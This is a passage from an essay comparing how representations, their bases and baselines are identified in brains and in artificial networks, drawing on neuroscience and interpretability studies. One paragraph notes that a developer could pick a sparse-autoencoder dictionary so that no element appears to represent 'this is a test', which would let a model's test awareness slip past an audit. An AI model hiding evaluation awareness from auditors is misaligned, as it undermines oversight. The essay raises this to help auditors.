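- For neurons, the usual standard is correlated activity. Whether two neurons match then depends on the reference distribution. The unit g, for example, looks the same as a unit that copies x1 if x2 is always on, but not if x2 varies independently.
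- For directions, the usual standard is cosine similarity, which makes sense only within a shared space. Even there, it depends on the scale of the units. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0, but if we double the first unit's activity, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a similarity of 0.6.
- For dictionary elements, researchers can compare encoder weights, decoder weights or the texts that activate each element. Counts of recurring features from two studies are comparable only if both used the same standard.

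There are further standards for comparing whole layers. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

Neuroscientists get around the problem by coarse-graining. They smooth spike sequences, average over many neurons or ignore exact positions until what remains is similar enough to recognise again. Mace adapts four requirements for this from Shea's work on artificial networks. A good classification of vehicles should capture something about how the system performs its task, leave out the details of particular patterns, apply to other systems that do the same thing, and help explain the system's success. Shea proposed clusters of activation vectors as the vehicles, and Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare this proposal with several others. Rotation preserves clusters, so they do not depend on the choice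 of axes.

Coarse-graining may remove the details that make a pattern a representation. Sparse autoencoders may be an example. Many of their directions do not recur from seed to seed, but the spaces those directions span are similar, so a researcher who counts spaces instead of directions will report a stable vehicle. That may be the right level of description, or it may merge several vehicles that the network keeps separate. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is reasonable scientific practice but does not show that the resulting vehicles are real.

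This conclusion seems too pessimistic for the units of a ReLU layer, because rotating them changes what the network computes and their boundaries do not depend on a researcher's threshold. The conclusion fits dictionary elements much better, since the experimenter chooses the dictionary's size and the sparsity rule.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, add that neuroscientists usually find vehicles by assigning content to them. An experimenter looks for activity that correlates with a cue or a movement, provisionally treats the activity as representing it, and then refines both the vehicle and the content. If so, it would be odd to call the vehicle real and the content merely useful. Researchers rely on content in the same way when they find a direction in a network by comparing positive and negative reviews. They rely on it less with autoencoders, which learn their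 directions without labels, and not at all with units, which come with the architecture. In artificial networks, then, researchers can sometimes identify the vehicle first and ask about its content afterwards.

### Is content part of the explanation?

Mace and Roskies criticise Frances Egan, who took part in the earlier dispute about logic gates. Her general view separates a scientific theory from the gloss that scientists put on it, according to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025), which opposes the view. The theory covers the mathematical function that a system computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and how internal states covary with things in the world under normal conditions. Content belongs to the gloss, so a neuroscientist may say that a cell represents faces because her readers want to know about faces, even though the cell covaries just as well with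 two dots above a curved line.

Egan's view makes many disputes about features less troubling. Two researchers can describe the same direction as "this is a test" and "this is stilted prose" and still agree about everything the model does. But this doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which description is true. On Egan's view, a description can be misleading or unhelpful, but it can be false only about the computation or the covariations. The view also doesn't settle which basis to use. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's overall function unchanged, so that function alone does not identify the vehicles.

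Heemskerk replies that content sometimes does explain. He accepts Egan's two conditions: scientists must use content to tell one kind of state from another, and something other than convenience must determine that content. His example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of cells in macaque brains that respond to faces. The two neuroscientists described each face by 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and hue. Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of these 50 numbers. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but all computed the same kind of function, so Heemskerk concludes that the researchers distinguished the two kinds by their content.

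Egan could answer that sums with different weights are different functions. Heemskerk responds that the weights look arbitrary until we know which aspects of a face they apply to. That is a good reason to mention faces in the explanation, but it doesn't make the example decisive against Egan. Her theory already includes covariation with things in the world, so she could mention the shapes of faces as part of that covariation without calling them content.

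Some claims about content depend less on the basis than others. Chang and Tsao reported that each cell responded to about six of the 50 dimensions on average. This number depends on the axes, which the researchers derived from a set of 200 photographs. A cell with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two shape dimensions responds to both, but in rotated coordinates its weights can be 1 and 0, so it responds to only one. The cell responds to shape in either case. The distinction between shape cells and appearance cells remains as long as the rotation does not mix shape dimensions with appearance dimensions.

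### Letting later stages decide

Heemskerk restricts content to what later stages of the system can recover, so that it doesn't depend on the researcher. Researchers can often decode more from a brain area than the rest of the brain does. In one study he cites, only part of the information that experimenters could decode was related to behaviour. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about format, noting that the signals leaving the retina already contain information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple weighted sum can extract it. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells and suggested that the brain reads the cells in the same way, but Heemskerk accepts that this suggestion needs more testing.

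This suggests that the correct basis is the one the network's later stages use. This test is easier to apply to artificial networks than to brains, because the weights show exactly what each later stage reads. Suppose one later unit reads only s1, the coordinate for language, and another reads only s2, the coordinate for style. Then the network itself divides the space into language and style, rather than into the mixtures u and v. If the later units read u and v instead, the reverse is true. Rotating the space doesn't change these results, because the weights that read it rotate as well.

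The criterion gives a clear answer where a few later parts read a few directions, but real networks are rarely that simple. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each MLP block has 3,072 units, and each unit reads its own direction in a residual stream of only 768 coordinates. The attention heads read further directions. Later stages therefore use too many overlapping directions to form a basis, and many of the units that read them are polysemantic. The criterion can still exclude a direction that nothing later responds to, but it doesn't guarantee a single decomposition, or one that people can understand.

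### Should we expect one correct decomposition?

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. They point out that scientists often describe mechanisms within mechanisms. An account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, but the firing can itself be explained by channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Neither level is the only real one. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, it is not necessarily a failure if sparse autoencoders of different sizes find features at different levels of detail. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

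The comparison is convincing for levels of detail. A direction for birds in a small dictionary and separate directions for owls and finches in a larger one can both be useful, just as descriptions of neurons and of their channels are. The comparison is less convincing for rotated bases, because language and style are not finer parts of u and v in the way that channels are parts of neurons. Each direction in one pair is a mixture of the two in the other, and both pairs describe the same plane completely. Pluralists can still prefer one pair, because their standard includes intervention. If separate later stages use language and style, moving the network's activity along u to make a text more French will also make it more formal.

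A pluralist might go further and say that content itself is relative to a decomposition. "Direction 12 stands for French" would then be short for "in this dictionary, direction 12 stands for French", and a different list of features from another dictionary would not contradict it. This view fits the experiments on autoencoders, and it does little harm when the aim is to understand how a model handles grammar. It is riskier in an audit. If the dictionary determines whether a model represents "this is a test", a developer could truthfully report that no element of the chosen dictionary stands for it. An auditor should then ask whether any later part of the model responds differently when the activity changes from that of a test to that of ordinary use, since the answer doesn't depend on the dictionary.

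## Do brains have a more determinate baseline and basis than artificial networks?

Brains have some advantages over artificial networks in fixing a baseline and basis, but these are mostly matters of degree, and some layers of artificial networks share them. The advantages come from a brain's physical parts, resting level of activity and evolutionary history, none of which a researcher picked. Perception may also make brains seem different, because a person who sees a red square does not seem to be seeing a green triangle under another description, while the features in a network can depend on the dictionary someone chose. However, researchers can examine a network far more thoroughly than a brain.

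### Resting activity as a baseline

Many neurons in the cortex fire spontaneously, even when nothing relevant is in view, and an input can raise or lower their firing rate. The spontaneous rate looks like a natural baseline because it is a property of the cell.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues studied how visual neurons use both directions. They recorded from 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, an intermediate area, while monkeys looked at thousands of photographs. Monkeys could not view enough pictures to fully map a neuron's preferences, so the researchers trained artificial networks to imitate the neurons and tested these "digital twins" on 1.2 million pictures. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well enough, 98% of those in V1 and 52% in V4.

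Many of these neurons had a raised resting rate, and one kind of picture pushed their firing above it while another kind pushed it below. The pictures that suppressed a neuron most were about as similar to one another as the pictures that excited it most, so the suppression was selective too. Using a convenient cut-off on a continuum, the researchers classed 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons as responding in this graded way. The rest fired strongly for a few pictures and stayed near their resting rate for most others.

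The choice of baseline affects how we describe a neuron that fires at rest. Suppose one fires 10 times a second at rest, 25 times for vertical edges and 4 times for fine texture (these numbers are invented). Texture suppresses the neuron relative to its resting rate, but seems to excite it weakly relative to silence, so a researcher who used silence as the baseline could easily miss the suppression.

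Experimenters still have to define rest. Karantzas and colleagues used the average rate over the 300 milliseconds before each series of pictures, while the monkey looked at a plain grey screen. The rate might be different in darkness or if the monkey were sleepier. The grey screen was a sensible choice, since the graded neurons' responses to natural pictures were centred near the rate it produced. But the resting rate is the brain's own baseline only if later cells respond to departures from it, and the experiment did not test that.

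Zero is more arbitrary in many parts of an artificial network. If a later unit computes w × a + b from an activation a, we can add 5 to every value of a and subtract 5w from b without changing the network's outputs, so zero is not a special value of a. A ReLU unit does have a natural "off" state, because its output stays flat for all inputs below the threshold, whatever number we assign to that level. But it can also have a baseline above that state. With a bias of 10, for example, its output is max(0, 10 + input), which is 10 when the input is zero and can rise or fall from there.

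Artificial networks often lack a resting condition, because their units compute nothing between inputs, whereas neurons stay active between stimuli. An image classifier can be given a grey image instead, though its training data may have included none. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because even an empty prompt usually contains a marker for the start of the text. Brains therefore have a somewhat better candidate for a baseline, but neuroscientists can also choose among several reference conditions.

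### The cost of rotating a population of neurons

Each neuron is a cell with its own connections, and firing uses energy. A rotated version of a neural population would need different cells with different wiring. Suppose two cells each respond to one feature, and each feature is present in 10% of scenes, independently of the other. On average, 0.2 cells are active per scene. If we replace the cells' activities x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, both new cells are active whenever exactly one feature is present, and the average rises to 0.37. The second cell would also need a negative firing rate in some scenes, which is impossible. A later cell that uses only one of the features would have to connect to both new cells.

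Rotating a transformer's residual stream requires no extra computation, since standard chips do the same multiplications whatever the values are. But rotating the units of a ReLU layer changes what the network computes, as it would for neurons. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the cause may be similar in brains, because biological neurons also have nonlinear responses. The important difference is therefore whether a layer can be rotated freely, and artificial networks have layers of both kinds.

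Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether brains and networks actually share axes. Their method, which later work on language models also uses, works like this:

1. Show the same stimuli to two systems and record the response of every unit (a neuron, a small piece of brain tissue or an artificial unit).
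2. Using some of the stimuli, match each unit in the second system with the most strongly correlated unit in the first.
3. Calculate the correlation within each pair on the remaining stimuli, and average these correlations.
4. Rotate the first system's activity and repeat the matching.

A fall in the score shows that the original axes matched better than the rotated ones. For example, suppose two brains each have one cell for s1 (language) and one for s2 (style), the independent coordinates used earlier. Their score is 1. If we rotate one brain's activity by 45 degrees, each new coordinate correlates at 0.71 with the other brain's cells, so the score drops to 0.71.

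Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks with different designs and objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. They also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The agreement between brains and networks is evidence that artificial networks have privileged axes too.

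The effect is weaker in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the residual streams of 12 models. They compared one small model with the others, and all 12 with brain scans of people reading sentences.

| What the language models were matched with | Average correlation, original axes | Average correlation, randomly rotated axes |
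|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to 243 other sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences were small, but rotation lowered the score in every pair of models and for every model compared with the brain. The researchers also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, which always beat the original axes, usually by much more than the original axes beat random ones. They call the original axes "partially canonical". Citing Khosla and colleagues' later full paper, they say that the original axes come much closer to the best match in sensory cortex and vision networks.

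This result is surprising for the residual stream, because Yamins and Nayebi's theorems give no reason to expect shared axes there. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the shared axes may result from training with the Adam optimizer. MLP units do have a privileged basis, and Adam may let some residual-stream coordinates take on the tuning of a few of those units.

### Matching tissue is not matching neurons

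The brain scans measured voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. If voxels match across people, neurons with similar preferences probably cluster in similar ways, but each neuron in one brain need not have a counterpart in another. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex* (2024) reports that electrodes at matching places in different people's brains had only weakly similar tuning, and that the similarity was extremely small at fine resolution. This may be because the fine arrangement of cells varies randomly from brain to brain, while the coarse arrangement is the same.

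Matching methods also involve choices. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) simulated a reference population of 100 units and two models of it. The first model had counterparts of all 100 units, plus 60 units of pure noise. The second had 100 units, only 80 of which had counterparts. A method that had to match every unit scored the second model higher (0.415 against 0.339). When the method could leave some units unmatched, it scored the first higher (0.715 against 0.645). On brain scans from two people, this version mostly discarded voxels with unreliable responses. But the share of units to leave out is also a choice, which the researchers made with a rule of thumb.

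*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) considers one-to-one matching too strict for comparing a single model with many subjects. Letting each neuron correspond to a weighted sum of the model's units solves that problem but may make it harder to tell the right mechanism from a wrong one. So even if every brain has a privileged basis, the number of axes two brains share depends partly on how strict the comparison is.

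### Can relations among neurons fix their content?

Perhaps brains need no outside choice of basis or baseline because the relations among neurons settle what each one represents. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, starts from the observation that a string of bits can be read as a picture or as music, while an experience of a red square cannot also be an experience of a green triangle. He defines

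Ambiguity = H(I | R)

where H is entropy, I is the interpretation and R is the representation. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the interpretation that remains once the representation is known.

He tested the idea on small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each has ten output units, one per digit. He shuffled the units, calculated how similar each unit's incoming weights were to every other unit's, and tried to work out from these similarities which unit stood for which digit. He averaged the similarities from five networks in which he knew each unit's digit, then searched all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's units for the one whose similarities best matched the average.

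The method identified every digit in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified only 38%, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so two networks can do the same job and still differ in how clearly their units can be identified from their internal relations.

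With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because the single similarity between them stays the same when the units are swapped.

Lässig also trained a decoder to estimate how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates explained up to 84% of the variation in distance. Distance alone doesn't give a pixel's full position, because pixels at the top and bottom can be equally far from the centre.

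In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) used a decoder to estimate the orientation preferences of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, many of which prefer edges at a particular angle. The decoder received only a table of the correlations among 512 neurons that had responded to the same film clips. Its average error was 25 degrees, compared with 41 degrees for the best fixed guess and 45 degrees for an uninformed one. It did much better for orientations near horizontal and vertical than for diagonals, where it was close to chance.

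It is surprising that this works at all, because orientations form a circle. Suppose the average correlations between four groups of neurons depend only on the angle between their preferred orientations (the numbers are invented):

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 45° | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 90° | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 135° | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

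The table stays the same if we add 45 degrees to every label or reverse the direction of the circle, so eight ways of labelling the groups fit equally well. The table shows which groups are neighbours, but not which group prefers 0 degrees.

Now suppose that neurons within the 90-degree group have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, while those within each of the other groups have a correlation of 0.3. The 90-degree group now stands out, so only two labellings fit, the true one and its mirror image, which swaps the 45- and 135-degree groups. Telling these two apart would require another irregularity.

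The real data had a similar asymmetry. In V1, neurons that preferred orientations near 90 degrees had the most similar responses, with an average correlation 1.77 times that of the other groups. They were also the most numerous, but the asymmetry remained when Lässig sampled every group equally. In a simulated population without the asymmetry, the decoder recovered the order of the orientations but not the frame, the position of 0 degrees on the circle. When Lässig added only this asymmetry, the decoder recovered the frame in all 15 runs. Lässig could not remove the asymmetry from the real data without revealing the labels, so the evidence that it fixes the frame in mice is indirect.

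### Where the labels came from

The decoder was not given the preferred orientations of the neurons it was tested on, but it was trained on thousands of labelled neurons from the same mouse. It could therefore learn that the most tightly related group prefers about 90 degrees. The correlations distinguish that group from the others, but they do not show that its neurons respond to edges or which orientation they prefer. The 90-degree preference also does not hold throughout mouse cortex. In a neighbouring area, the most tightly related group preferred about 112 degrees.

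The digit experiments need a similar key, because the reference came from networks whose digits Lässig already knew. He has therefore shown that relations can identify a content when we already know the possible contents and how they are related, but not that the relations alone make a neuron represent something.

A defender could reply that labels are only how we discover the connection. We also needed labelled samples to learn which spectral lines belong to sodium, but the labels did not make those samples sodium. This is a fair point, and the decoder did work without labels on new neurons. But we have an independent account of what makes an atom sodium, whereas theories of content disagree about what determines content. The decoder's success is compatible with several of these theories, including ones that appeal to causes in the world.

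The relations also depend on the stimuli. When Lässig tested the decoder on correlations from parts of the film not used in training, its error rose by about 8.5 degrees. In recordings from 33 other mice, correlations during moving stripes contained information about orientation, but correlations during natural films contained almost none. The relations therefore depend on the reference distribution here too, even though the decoder isn't given the stimuli.

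### Mixed selectivity, drift and borrowed axes

A single neuron in a brain does not necessarily represent one thing. De Varda and colleagues describe recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques in which many neurons responded to several aspects of a task at once, and their tuning changed with the context. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, the biological counterpart of polysemantic units. In the human language network, the same regions support both word meanings and syntax. De Varda and colleagues suggest that brain areas may lie on a spectrum, with sensory areas, which have strongly privileged axes, at one end and language areas nearer the other. On this view, a language model may resemble the language parts of a brain more than a vision network does.

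A neuron's role can also change over time even when the animal's behaviour doesn't, which neuroscientists call representational drift. The cells in a mouse's hippocampus that are active at one spot in a familiar enclosure may be partly replaced by other cells over several weeks, so a researcher who claims that a cell represents that spot may need to specify when. If the distances between activity patterns stay the same while the cells change, drift amounts to a slow rotation, and the population could still represent the same things. If the distances change too, the brain areas that receive the population's signals may have to keep adjusting how they respond to them. A released language model usually has fixed weights, so a direction in its activations will keep responding to the same input in the same way.

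Even the axes that neuroscientists find in the brain are sometimes defined using an artificial network. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, recorded from electrodes in 14 patients as they looked at 500 photographs. They described each photograph by its features in an image-recognition network, then used regression to find the weighted sum of features that best predicted each electrode's signal. They treated this sum as the electrode's preferred axis. In the fusiform gyrus, an area important for recognising faces and objects, they found these axes for 41% of the visually responsive sites on the left side and 44% on the right.

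The researchers interpreted the axes by applying principal component analysis to the network's features for the same photographs. The axes often lined up with the difference between natural and artificial objects, or between animate and inanimate ones. The researchers also compared different layers of the network and repeated the analysis with other pictures, so there is good reason to think the sites respond to graded visual properties. But a different network might have described those properties with different features, and other photographs might have yielded different components. The axes are directions in a model of the stimuli, which is a different kind of basis from the neurons themselves. The electrode signals also averaged the activity of many neurons.

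### Whose history do we know better?

Theories that base content on function may have more facts to draw on in animals than in language models, because a frog's survival depends on catching real food, while a language model's initial training doesn't depend on truth. However, no one recorded the frog's evolutionary history, so researchers have to infer what its brain states evolved to do.

Developers of an artificial network can record its training examples, its objective and its weights at many stages of training. De Varda and colleagues used 29 saved stages of Pythia models to find out when the shared axes appear. For each of five sizes, they compared two models trained from different random starting points. The advantage of the original axes over rotated ones was about 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end, with much of the increase coming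 late. Researchers cannot inspect a brain's development from random starting points in this way, or rerun evolution with a different seed.

Experiments on networks can also test historical explanations of brains. Srivastava and colleagues point out that artificial networks develop units selective for particular categories, although their training includes no information about which categories matter to people. Selective responses can therefore arise without an evolutionary history in which those categories mattered. The brain's selective responses to faces, places and food may still be due to their importance to our ancestors, which seems a natural explanation.

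Companies often keep the records of their networks' training private, which limits who can use them. Even a complete record may not be enough to determine whether a direction represents truth or what raters accept. This is still easier to investigate in networks than in brains, because researchers can change the training data and train another copy of the network.

### Better access to networks

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network and repeat a run with almost no variation. Most brain recordings cover a small sample of neurons or pool the activity of many. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that a small sample gives undistorted estimates of the distances between activity patterns if the neurons are chosen at random. Electrodes do not sample quite at random, since they detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. Brain responses also vary when the same stimulus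 is repeated. De Varda and colleagues kept only the most reliable fifth of the language-selective voxels for their main analysis.

Brains and artificial networks differ even more in how precisely researchers can intervene on them. Electrical stimulation usually affects many neighbouring cells as well as the target. Newer optical methods can activate chosen cells, but only a small fraction of those in a brain. In an artificial network, a researcher can patch a single unit, leave everything else as it was, and test the same change on thousands of inputs.

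Digital twins give neuroscientists some of this freedom, but a twin can be wrong in ways that ordinary tests miss. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences emerged when researchers used the models to design images meant to control neurons' firing precisely and showed those images to monkeys.

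Neuroscientists also can't easily tell what a recording has missed. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. If brains do the same, a neuroscientist who infers a region's function from its strongest signals could overlook a complex feature that the region also computes. With an artificial network, researchers can choose a task that requires both kinds of feature and measure how unequal the signals are.

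Researchers have better access to artificial networks than to brains, so they are better able to resolve underdetermination in networks. That access can also reveal that several explanations work. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for tiny networks because they could test every possible circuit. Nobody can run that search on a brain, so the lack of rival explanations in neuroscience is weak evidence that only one exists.
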